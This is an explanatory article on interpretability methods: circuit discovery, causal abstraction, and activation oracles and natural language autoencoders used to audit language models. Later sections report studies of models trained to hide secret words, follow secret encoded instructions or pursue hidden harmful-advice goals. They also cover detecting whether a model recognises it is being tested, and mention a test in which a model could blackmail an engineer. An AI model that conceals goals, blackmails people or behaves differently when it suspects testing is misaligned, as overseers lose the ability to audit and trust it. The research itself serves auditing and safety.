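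The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits found under the same condition and 0.366 between two found under different conditions. But each model's circuits performed about as well on data from another run in the same condition as on their own data. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared under at least three of the five conditions provided at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Edges found under only one condition improved accuracy under the others almost as much as under their own.

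In the largest model, however, circuits found with more common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on more common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits found with rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

As a positive control, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Their tests correctly found differences in both the circuits and their behaviour, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms.

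The transfer results are stronger evidence than the circuits' agreement on individual examples. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But each circuit was right about 88% to 96% of the time, so they would agree on 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The raw agreement therefore doesn't conflict with Mahale's low kappa. In both studies, the circuits may share the main computation but fail on different examples.

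Makou and colleagues used one search method and changed the words, while Mahale kept the task fixed and changed the method. The studies also used different tasks and models, so the copying results make a shared mechanism plausible for the indirect object task but don't establish one. A stronger test would take accurate circuits that different methods found for the indirect object task and check whether the edges those circuits share can do the task alone.

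### Which assumptions hold for this circuit

The existence assumption holds approximately. If GPT-2 small detects repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence didn't cause the errors by itself. But the three-step algorithm would discard both names when both are repeated, and the model still ranked "Mary" higher about 77% of the time, so it must also use other information, as the experiments with the object suggest.

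The evidence that the model uses the circuit is the strongest. Path patching changes the model's answer through the routes the explanation predicts, and removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. These results support the roles of the main groups of heads better than they support every edge, since about a fifth of the edges hardly matter.

For most correct answers, the task can be localised to a small circuit. A version of the circuit with 963 edges, about 3% of the network's total, gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of Geng and colleagues' test sentences. But the behaviour as a whole isn't confined to the circuit, because the rest of the network retains information about the task and the 26 heads don't account for most of the model's errors. The heads also need MLPs, which the claim that 26 heads do the task leaves out.

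The circuit isn't unique in the sense of being the only set of heads or edges that fits the evidence. Smaller circuits do about as well, and reasonable changes to the search produce different ones. Most of the accurate circuits may still share one underlying computation, but a faithfulness score can't establish this because it compares outputs, not the steps that produce them.

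## Causal abstraction: which algorithm the network runs

A circuit identifies the parts of a network that carry out a task, but not the steps they follow. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that researchers already know how a network works in one sense, since they can read every weight and activation. But they lack a description that a person can follow, such as "find the name that occurs only once", and a way to check that it describes the network and not just the task.

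Asking which algorithm a network runs assumes that it runs an algorithm of this kind and that the evidence is enough to determine which one. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if no rival fits the evidence equally well, apart from harmless variations such as swapping the labels 0 and 1.

### Two pathways and three circuits

Identifiability already fails in the toy network that copies its input X into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works out which tests settle how it operates. The table compares the network's output with the predictions of three circuits, each of which holds any node outside it at 0:

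| Test | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows can't distinguish the circuits. The output is overdetermined, because each pathway is enough to produce it alone. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied and eliminates {A, B}, the correct answer.

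The interventions in the other four rows do separate them. Suppose X is 1 half the time and a researcher runs the network equally often under five conditions: no intervention, A set to 0, A set to 1, B set to 0 and B set to 1. Then {A} and {B} are each wrong in 20% of the runs, and {A, B} is never wrong. Adding a new kind of test cannot increase the number of perfect explanations and may reduce it.

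### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

In one search, the researchers started from the network. They listed every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, ran each set alone, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, which requires a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs has values of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.5 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 1.5. Each choice affects the possible readings of later neurons, and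 the researchers followed up every combination. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

In the other search, the researchers started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could correspond to each gate. Their test here was stricter. They set a gate to the value it would have on a different input, set the matching neurons to their values on that same input, and checked that the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. They found 159 mappings from gates to neurons that passed for every pair of inputs, including some for each algorithm.

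The 45,543 readings are weaker evidence of ambiguity than the 159 mappings, because the researchers checked them only on ordinary runs. For example, a second XOR network had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. Two of these readings differ only in the output gate, and they disagree only when both neurons feeding it are 0. None of the four inputs produces that combination, but swapping in one neuron's value from another input would, and the result would refute one of the readings.

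When Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR on this second network by swapping values, only four passed, with a total of 12 mappings onto the network. The table of mappings shows that all four formulas check whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is, and that all 12 mappings use the same neuron to detect that both are. The mappings differ in how they assign the remaining steps to neurons that do the same job, as with A and B. The search covered only formulas built from AND, OR and NOT with a limited number of steps, but within that range the network's algorithm is much less ambiguous than its location.

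As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Some changes to the training reduced the numbers:

- Training one network on several gates at once left fewer explanations for each gate, but the effect levelled off after four gates.
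- Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed, but not the number of mappings per algorithm.
- Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6. The number of readings, however, rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

Preferring sparser circuits did not single out one explanation either. The researchers also found multiple explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so training is not the source of the ambiguity. This is not a dead salmon result, because those networks do compute the gate.

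### How causal abstraction tests an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this kind of swapping to larger networks. It treats an algorithm as a set of variables with a rule for computing each from earlier ones. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing its variables has the same effect as matching changes to the network's activations.

A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input has four items, and the answer is "true" if the comparisons x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ have the same result. One algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then compares L with R. Another computes L and does everything else in a single step. A third copies x₁ into a variable and works out the answer from there. All three algorithms always give the same answer, so only interventions can distinguish them.

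To test whether a layer of the network contains L, a researcher performs an interchange intervention:

1. Choose a base input, such as (a, a, b, c), for which L is true and R is false. The answer is "false".
2. Choose a source input for which L is false, such as (a, b, c, c).
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give L its value from the source. Now L and R are both false, so the algorithm predicts "true".
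4. Run the network on both inputs and save the layer's activations, h for the base and h' for the source.
5. Use an alignment map φ to rewrite each activation as a new list of numbers of the same length, in which certain positions stand for L.
6. Replace the numbers in those positions of φ(h) with the ones from φ(h'), turn the result back into an activation with the inverse map φ⁻¹, and let the network continue.

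The swap succeeds if the network now answers "true". The share of swaps that succeed is the interchange-intervention accuracy. The map must be invertible so that the new list contains the same information as the activation.

The choice of φ determines what counts as a location. If φ leaves the activation unchanged, L must occupy particular neurons. If φ is a rotation, L can occupy any set of perpendicular directions, and the patch along a single direction is the special case in which L occupies just one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can look for such a rotation in the same way as it looks for a single direction. A non-linear φ allows L to occupy curved and tangled regions of the activation space.

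*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) stresses that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, a researcher has to assign each one a separate group of numbers. Even then, several alignment maps can link the same network to the same algorithm, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

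### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Every layer is input-injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different activations.
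- Every layer is output-surjective, meaning that for each possible answer, some activation at that layer makes the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps between activations that inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers perform in practice. Its conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights is input-injective with probability 1. Output-surjectivity can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but earlier work suggests that these models can nearly always produce every token.

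A network that computes XOR illustrates the proof. The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce four different activations, by the injectivity condition. Let φ map these to the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either number in a pair is enough to identify the input. The first number will stand for a variable V, and the second is spare.

Take 00 as the base and 10 as the source. Swapping the first number gives (3, 1), which no input produces. The inverse map has to turn this pair into some activation, but the network's ordinary behaviour places no constraint on which one. It can therefore depend on the algorithm we want to find:

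- Suppose V is a copy of the first input, and the algorithm outputs 1 if V differs from the second input. After the swap, V is 1 and the second input is 0, so the output should be 1.
- Suppose V records whether both inputs are 1, and the algorithm outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and V is 0. After the swap, V is still 0 and neither base input is 1, so the output should be 0.

φ⁻¹ can fit the algorithm that copies the first input by sending (3, 1) to an activation that makes the network output 1, or fit the other algorithm by sending the same pair to an activation that makes the network output 0. Surjectivity guarantees that both activations exist. φ⁻¹ can handle the other 11 mixed pairs in the same way, using a different activation for each so that the map stays invertible. Both algorithms then reach an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, because the alignment map acts as a lookup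 table for each algorithm's answers and the network only outputs them.

The full proof builds such a map for each layer in turn. It works for infinitely many inputs because a single real number can identify any member of a countable set. It shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

### High scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned by comparing three kinds of φ: the identity, rotations, and reversible neural networks of adjustable size. They started with the hierarchical equality task, using vectors of four random numbers as items. The network they analyzed had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate.

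With rotations, the accuracy for L and R fell sharply in the third layer, as earlier research had found, but with the non-linear map it was nearly perfect in every layer. Whether the network appears to keep the two comparisons in the third layer therefore depends on the choice of φ.

The researchers then replaced the network with an untrained one, which doesn't run the algorithm being tested. With the most complex map, the best of five runs still reached over 80% accuracy on new test inputs.

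The exception was the algorithm that copies x₁, for which even the non-linear map stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. The activations still contained the information, since all 1.28 million inputs produced different ones, but the map was too small to use it. It reached over 99% on its own training data when it had only 1,000 examples to fit, but never more than 55% when it had 1.28 million. Activations for inputs with the same answer could also be extremely close together. In the third layer, the closest pair was about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for inputs with different answers. The theorem requires only that activations differ, but a trained map needs differences it can detect. In practice, the theorem's "any algorithm" is therefore limited to algorithms simple enough for the map to learn.

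The results for the Mary and John task were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm whose one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. With the non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size.

This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network already solves the task. An untrained Pythia can't identify who should receive the gift, yet after a swap it outputs the answer that the algorithm predicts. The alignment map must have supplied the missing computation. Researchers can check for this by comparing a network's accuracy with and without swaps. If accuracy is higher with swaps, the map is performing part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues found that this sometimes happens even when the map is a rotation.

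### Restricting the map to rotations

The usual reply is to allow only rotations, which assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces. In support of this assumption, accuracy with rotations in the largest Pythia model rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while accuracy with an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear assumption, but that they can't justify it formally.

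The other observation comes from networks for which Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm. In this task, p, q and r are three comparisons, and the answer is "true" if p and q are both true or q and r are both true. One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r", then checks whether either is true. The other computes q and "p or r", then checks whether both are true. Sutter and colleagues trained each network to hold one algorithm's variables in fixed groups of neurons, then tested it for both algorithms. With rotations, the right algorithm scored 100% in the layer where they had placed its variables. The wrong one scored about 75% in networks trained on the first algorithm and 65% in those trained on the second. With the non-linear map, the wrong algorithm also scored close to 100%.

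This is the closest thing in the study to a positive control, and it shows that rotations can pick the right algorithm from two candidates. But the case is favourable because the researchers had put the variables in separate neurons, where a rotation can easily find them. An ordinary network may not store its variables this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. It also reports that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although such models do have features that need several dimensions. The linear assumption therefore looks reasonable for language models, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which would tend to miss exceptions.

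Rotations can also find variables that aren't there, as with the patches that worked through dormant routes in GPT-2. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In some tasks, rotations were too limited to recover meaningful representations, but a more flexible kind of linear map increased the risk of spurious pathways. In one such pathway, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting φ to linear maps rules out the lookup table in the proof, but a high score is still not sufficient evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

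### Testing the map on new names

A lookup table should fail on entries it doesn't contain. In the main Mary and John experiment, the training and test data had no sentences in common, but they used the same names. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names in the test sentences. They could no longer find an alignment for the random model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still reached 100%, and rotations still did reasonably well.

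This reply is the most convincing because it separates the trained model from the random one even when the map is very flexible. It works only if a network that really uses a variable encodes it the same way for familiar and unfamiliar names. That is plausible for a variable about word order, but a network could store some variables differently for different kinds of input, and then a correct alignment would also fail.

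The result also depends on how new the test inputs are. In the hierarchical equality task, the random network scored over 80% on vectors that had not been used to fit the map. In the task with p, q and r, the wrong algorithm scored almost perfectly on fresh inputs. Testing on ordinary held-out data therefore revealed neither error. Changing the names did reveal that the map had supplied the computation for an untrained model, but Sutter and colleagues did not test whether changing them would also reveal a wrong algorithm in a trained one.

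### Limiting the map's complexity

Researchers can also allow non-linear maps but keep them small. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training advanced. A four-layer map already had nearly perfect alignment with the randomly initialized model, though its alignment dipped at step 1,000. Training therefore made the variable easier to extract, which is a finding about the model, unlike the eight-layer map's perfect score.

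This approach assumes that a network's own encodings are simpler than the ones a map would have to create. Deciding how complex the map can be involves the same trade-off that Hewitt and Liang faced with probes, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to make that decision. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* sets a limit by definition, requiring linear maps that can't lengthen any activation. This makes different networks easier to compare, but a limit chosen for convenience may exclude the encoding a particular network uses.

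A null model provides a less arbitrary limit. A researcher could train maps of each size on the real network and on random networks, and trust only the sizes that succeed on the real network and fail on the random ones. By this standard, the eight-layer map would be too complex for the Mary and John task. As with circuits, though, the comparison would not help a researcher choose between two algorithms that both fit the real network.

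### Whether there has to be one algorithm

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise be satisfied with any algorithm that lets them do so reliably. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies on behalf of those who think that a network implements one true algorithm. They can hold that view, but they need evidence that singles out the algorithm. High interchange-intervention accuracy isn't enough, because an incompatible algorithm could score just as high.

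The comparison with physics fits the four formulas for XOR better than it fits the unrestricted maps. All four formulas correctly predicted the result of every possible swap between inputs, so choosing between them makes little practical difference. The alignment with the random Pythia model stopped working when the names changed, so it wouldn't help even someone who cares only about prediction.

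## Language models that answer questions about activations

Sutter and colleagues found that a sufficiently flexible alignment map can supply a computation that the network lacks. Some newer interpretability tools are far more flexible than those maps because they use a whole language model to read activations. An activation oracle receives another model's activations and a question in plain English, such as "Is the model hiding something?", and writes an answer. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question.

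Anyone who relies on the language model's answer assumes that the activation contains the information and that the language model got it from there. But a language model will answer almost any question fluently, and it can base its answer on the wording of the question, the text near the activation or its own knowledge.

### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four language models. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, the target. A researcher runs the target on some text and saves a few activations from one layer. The oracle then gets a separate prompt, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each saved activation. After the oracle's second layer, the saved activations enter at the question marks:

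h'_i = h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖,

where h_i is the oracle's own activation at question mark i and v_i is the saved one. The formula keeps the direction of v_i and rescales it to the length of h_i. The oracle never sees the text that the target read.

The training data consist of about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", paired with activations from conversations that followed those instructions;
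- yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true;
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the saved activations.

The token predictions make up about 600,000 of the examples. Researchers can take the answers for all three kinds from the text or its labels. Nobody has a list of right answers to questions like "What is the model planning?", so an oracle can only learn to answer them by generalising from easier ones.

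### Hidden words and hidden goals

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with known secrets. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. On a second task, in which Llama 3.3 70B followed secret encoded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

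The secret words are a good test because the target never writes them, so the oracle can't find them in the surrounding text. Without activations, its input would be the same for all 20 versions, so its average accuracy could be at most 5%.

The oracles also found traces of hidden goals. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give bad advice in one area, such as risky financial tips. They ran the original and retrained models on the same harmless prompt, gave the oracle the difference between their activations, and asked it what was happening in the text. An auditing agent that read the answers usually identified the area of the bad advice, about as well as it did with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

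In another test, models learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle received activations only from a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva", which didn't contain the answers. It correctly named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time on the three open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5.

All these tests are positive controls. They show that an oracle can sometimes find a secret that exists, but not what it writes when there is no secret.

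### Answers that come from somewhere else

The question "What is the secret word in this text?" presupposes that there is a secret word. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) put questions like this to four oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model*. Almost all the wrong answers named none of the 20 secret words. The oracles often answered "secret" or "password" instead, taking the word from the question.

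Leading questions make this problem worse. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that simple rewording shifted the scores of the paper's own oracles by about 10% in either direction. One example replaces "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question already contains a plausible reason. The oracles also confabulated, making fluent, specific, unsupported claims. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle claimed that the model gave its answer because a brand name was memorable.

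An oracle can also reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, as it learns to do from most of its training examples. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, call this text inversion. They asked an oracle why a reasoning model was about to change its approach. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific, and only about 5% were also answers that a language model could not give after reading the preceding text.

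They then edited the reasoning so that the model would change its approach for a different reason. In one case, where the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, they replaced an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but the phrase "units digit" appeared in the text just before the activations. In every case where the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from the nearby text.

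The third source is the oracle's own knowledge. Qwen3 gives censored answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. An oracle built from Qwen3 will report that the model is withholding information, but the oracle learned about the same events from the same training data. On some of these subjects, the oracle's answers contained more information when it received no activations, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship. Jakkli and colleagues recommend always running an oracle without activations for comparison. This serves as a null model, because any success must come from the question or the oracle's knowledge.

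### Identical words, different states

To rule out text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues kept the words the same and changed what came before them. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one with something missing. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its floor area. They took 54 neutral phrases from the target's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both versions.

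The oracle never correctly identified the missing information. It reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was. It must have done so about as often when something was missing, because its verdict was the same for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases.

The identical verdicts are evidence against the oracle only if the activations at those phrases differ in a relevant way. The target model may not have been representing the gap at that moment, and one could test this by training a probe to separate the two versions. The false alarms are errors either way, because the oracle described a problem that didn't exist.

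Other answers were too vague to be proved wrong. In a test on 33 reasoning problems from mathematics, physics and logic, a language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers vague or generic. When asked for a specific answer, the oracle often invented one. For example, when asked to predict the result of a calculation before the target wrote it, it kept answering "10" and "12", even when the results were 138 and −8,369.

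The oracles did better when the question was narrower. Given four possible reasons for a change of approach, one oracle chose correctly 66% of the time across 15 cases, compared with 47% for a language model that was given only the words at that point. An oracle also detected a weak "pirate" direction that researchers had added to the target's activations, even though the target's text had not yet visibly changed. The second result is more convincing because the oracle could not have inferred the answer from the text.

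### Improved training and calibration

Part of the poor performance comes from how researchers score the answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen answered "No" to many yes-or-no questions regardless of the activation. On a test for sycophancy (adopting the user's preferred answer), the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its probability of "Yes" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with an AUROC of 0.83. Scoring doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, since Jakkli and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own sycophancy test, though that test used just 20 prompts.

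Bauer and colleagues also improved the training data. They had a language model split a target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, used more text that the target had written itself, and doubled the strength of the inserted activations. Together, the changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bauer and colleagues still describe the capability gains as marginal and say that the new oracles hallucinate frequently.

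An oracle that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared several measures of confidence on the secret-word task, using 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. They asked the oracle to state its confidence as a number, sampled 20 answers and measured their agreement, or made the oracle choose from the 20 possible words. The AUROC columns show how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones:

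| Oracle for | Correct, free text | Correct, forced choice | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was more confident on average when it was wrong. Agreement between samples was a much better guide. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the task, 46.6% of single answers were right. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised this to 94.3%, but discarded about four fifths of the cases.

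Forced choice was the most accurate, which suggests that the oracles often pick up information they don't write down. But it needs a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal won't have. The list also had no "none of these" option, and every target in the study had a secret, so the results don't show how confident an oracle would be about a model without one.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

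Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to avoid leading questions by not asking any. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The first, the describer, turns an activation into text, and the second, the rebuilder, turns the text back into an activation. Each training step works as follows:

1. The describer reads an activation h and writes a description z of at most about 500 tokens.
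2. The rebuilder reads only z and produces a guess, ĥ.
3. The loss is the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression to make better guesses, and the describer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller loss.

The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The first attempts were unstable, and some produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of the text before each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries from a prompt asking what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point, and the researchers acknowledge that the prompt is leading. A further penalty keeps the describer close to this style during the main training. The describer therefore starts out listing four or five features for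 every activation, whether or not the activation contains that many distinct features.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. An oracle would have helped only if somebody had thought to ask about Russian, and the question might have suggested the answer.

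The researchers also used the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the rebuilder, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time. The word "mouse" in the edited text may itself have made "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, they replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model chose odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the description captured something that affects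 the choice.

### Why the loss does not require true sentences

The loss measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, not whether the text used to rebuild it is true. If the describer wrote "German" for every activation from French text and "French" for every activation from German text, the rebuilder would learn the reversed code, and the loss would be the same as for accurate descriptions. The initial training on summaries makes such a complete reversal unlikely, but the loss doesn't rule it out.

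Smaller errors can even help reconstruction. A description that names the wrong king of the right dynasty still indicates roughly where the activation lies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes identifying a state from describing what it does. Good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but a false sentence can contain that information too.

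Some experimental evidence also supports this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner in which autoencoders with different starting points rebuilt activations about equally well, even though some gave more plausible descriptions than others.

### False claims in the descriptions

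Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model had read. False claims were common, although most were related to the subject. For one passage about Korean history, the describer named a historical source that the passage didn't include. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for their themes and check important findings by other methods.

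They also tested whether they could use the rebuilder to identify false claims. If a claim doesn't match the activation, deleting it should barely worsen the reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was false.

In the original study, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text. This standard is strict because it counts any claim that the text neither states nor implies, but some claims were plainly wrong. For a sentence giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered three different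 names, all false.

A language model that read only one of these descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can therefore point to the right passage even if the passage doesn't support most of its claims.

### Checks on evaluation awareness

Anthropic uses these autoencoders to detect whether a model represents a situation as a test even when the model doesn't say so. Nobody can look up the right answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions changed when they should. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. The automatic grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

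The control was a set of transcripts from ordinary use. The method flagged 2 of 50 conversations with the coding tool Claude Code, and both were about designing evaluations. Any one of the 50 descriptions could trigger a flag, so this low rate is good evidence that the describer doesn't mention tests at random. The flag rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Comparing these rates with 5% is imprecise, because 2 flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate for ordinary use of about 0.5% to 14%.

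Two interventions also had the expected effects. Adding a direction associated with being tested made the descriptions mention tests more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate of these mentions fell or stayed the same for each one, though some differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks show some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they deny that this state must be a belief about being tested. A state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formats would respond in the same way. Their objection limits what the descriptions can show about any beliefs the model may have, but it matters less for comparing how artificial different evaluations appear to the model.

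The measure also misses cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model said it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed that suspicion. A sample of fifty random tokens can easily miss one short remark, and even descriptions of tokens next to the remark didn't mention a test. So a transcript without a flag is weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

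### True accounts against false rivals

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the rebuilder can tell a true account of an activation from a false one. The test used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations. For an account c and an activation h, the score was

cos(rebuilder(c), h),

the cosine similarity between the activation rebuilt from the account and the real one. The describer's own text served as the true account, and it competed with up to eight alternatives. Because the rebuilder was trained together with the describer and the score uses the real activation, the test should favour the tool.

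The true account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of other activations. Denamganaï then had another language model write fluent rivals that changed one, two or four claims. One rival, for example, only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The true account won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against these rivals. With one changed claim, it won 60.2%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes chance.

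This is because harmless rewording affected the score more than a false claim did. The rebuilt activation was typically about 22 degrees away from the real one. A rival with one false claim increased this error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that preserved every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

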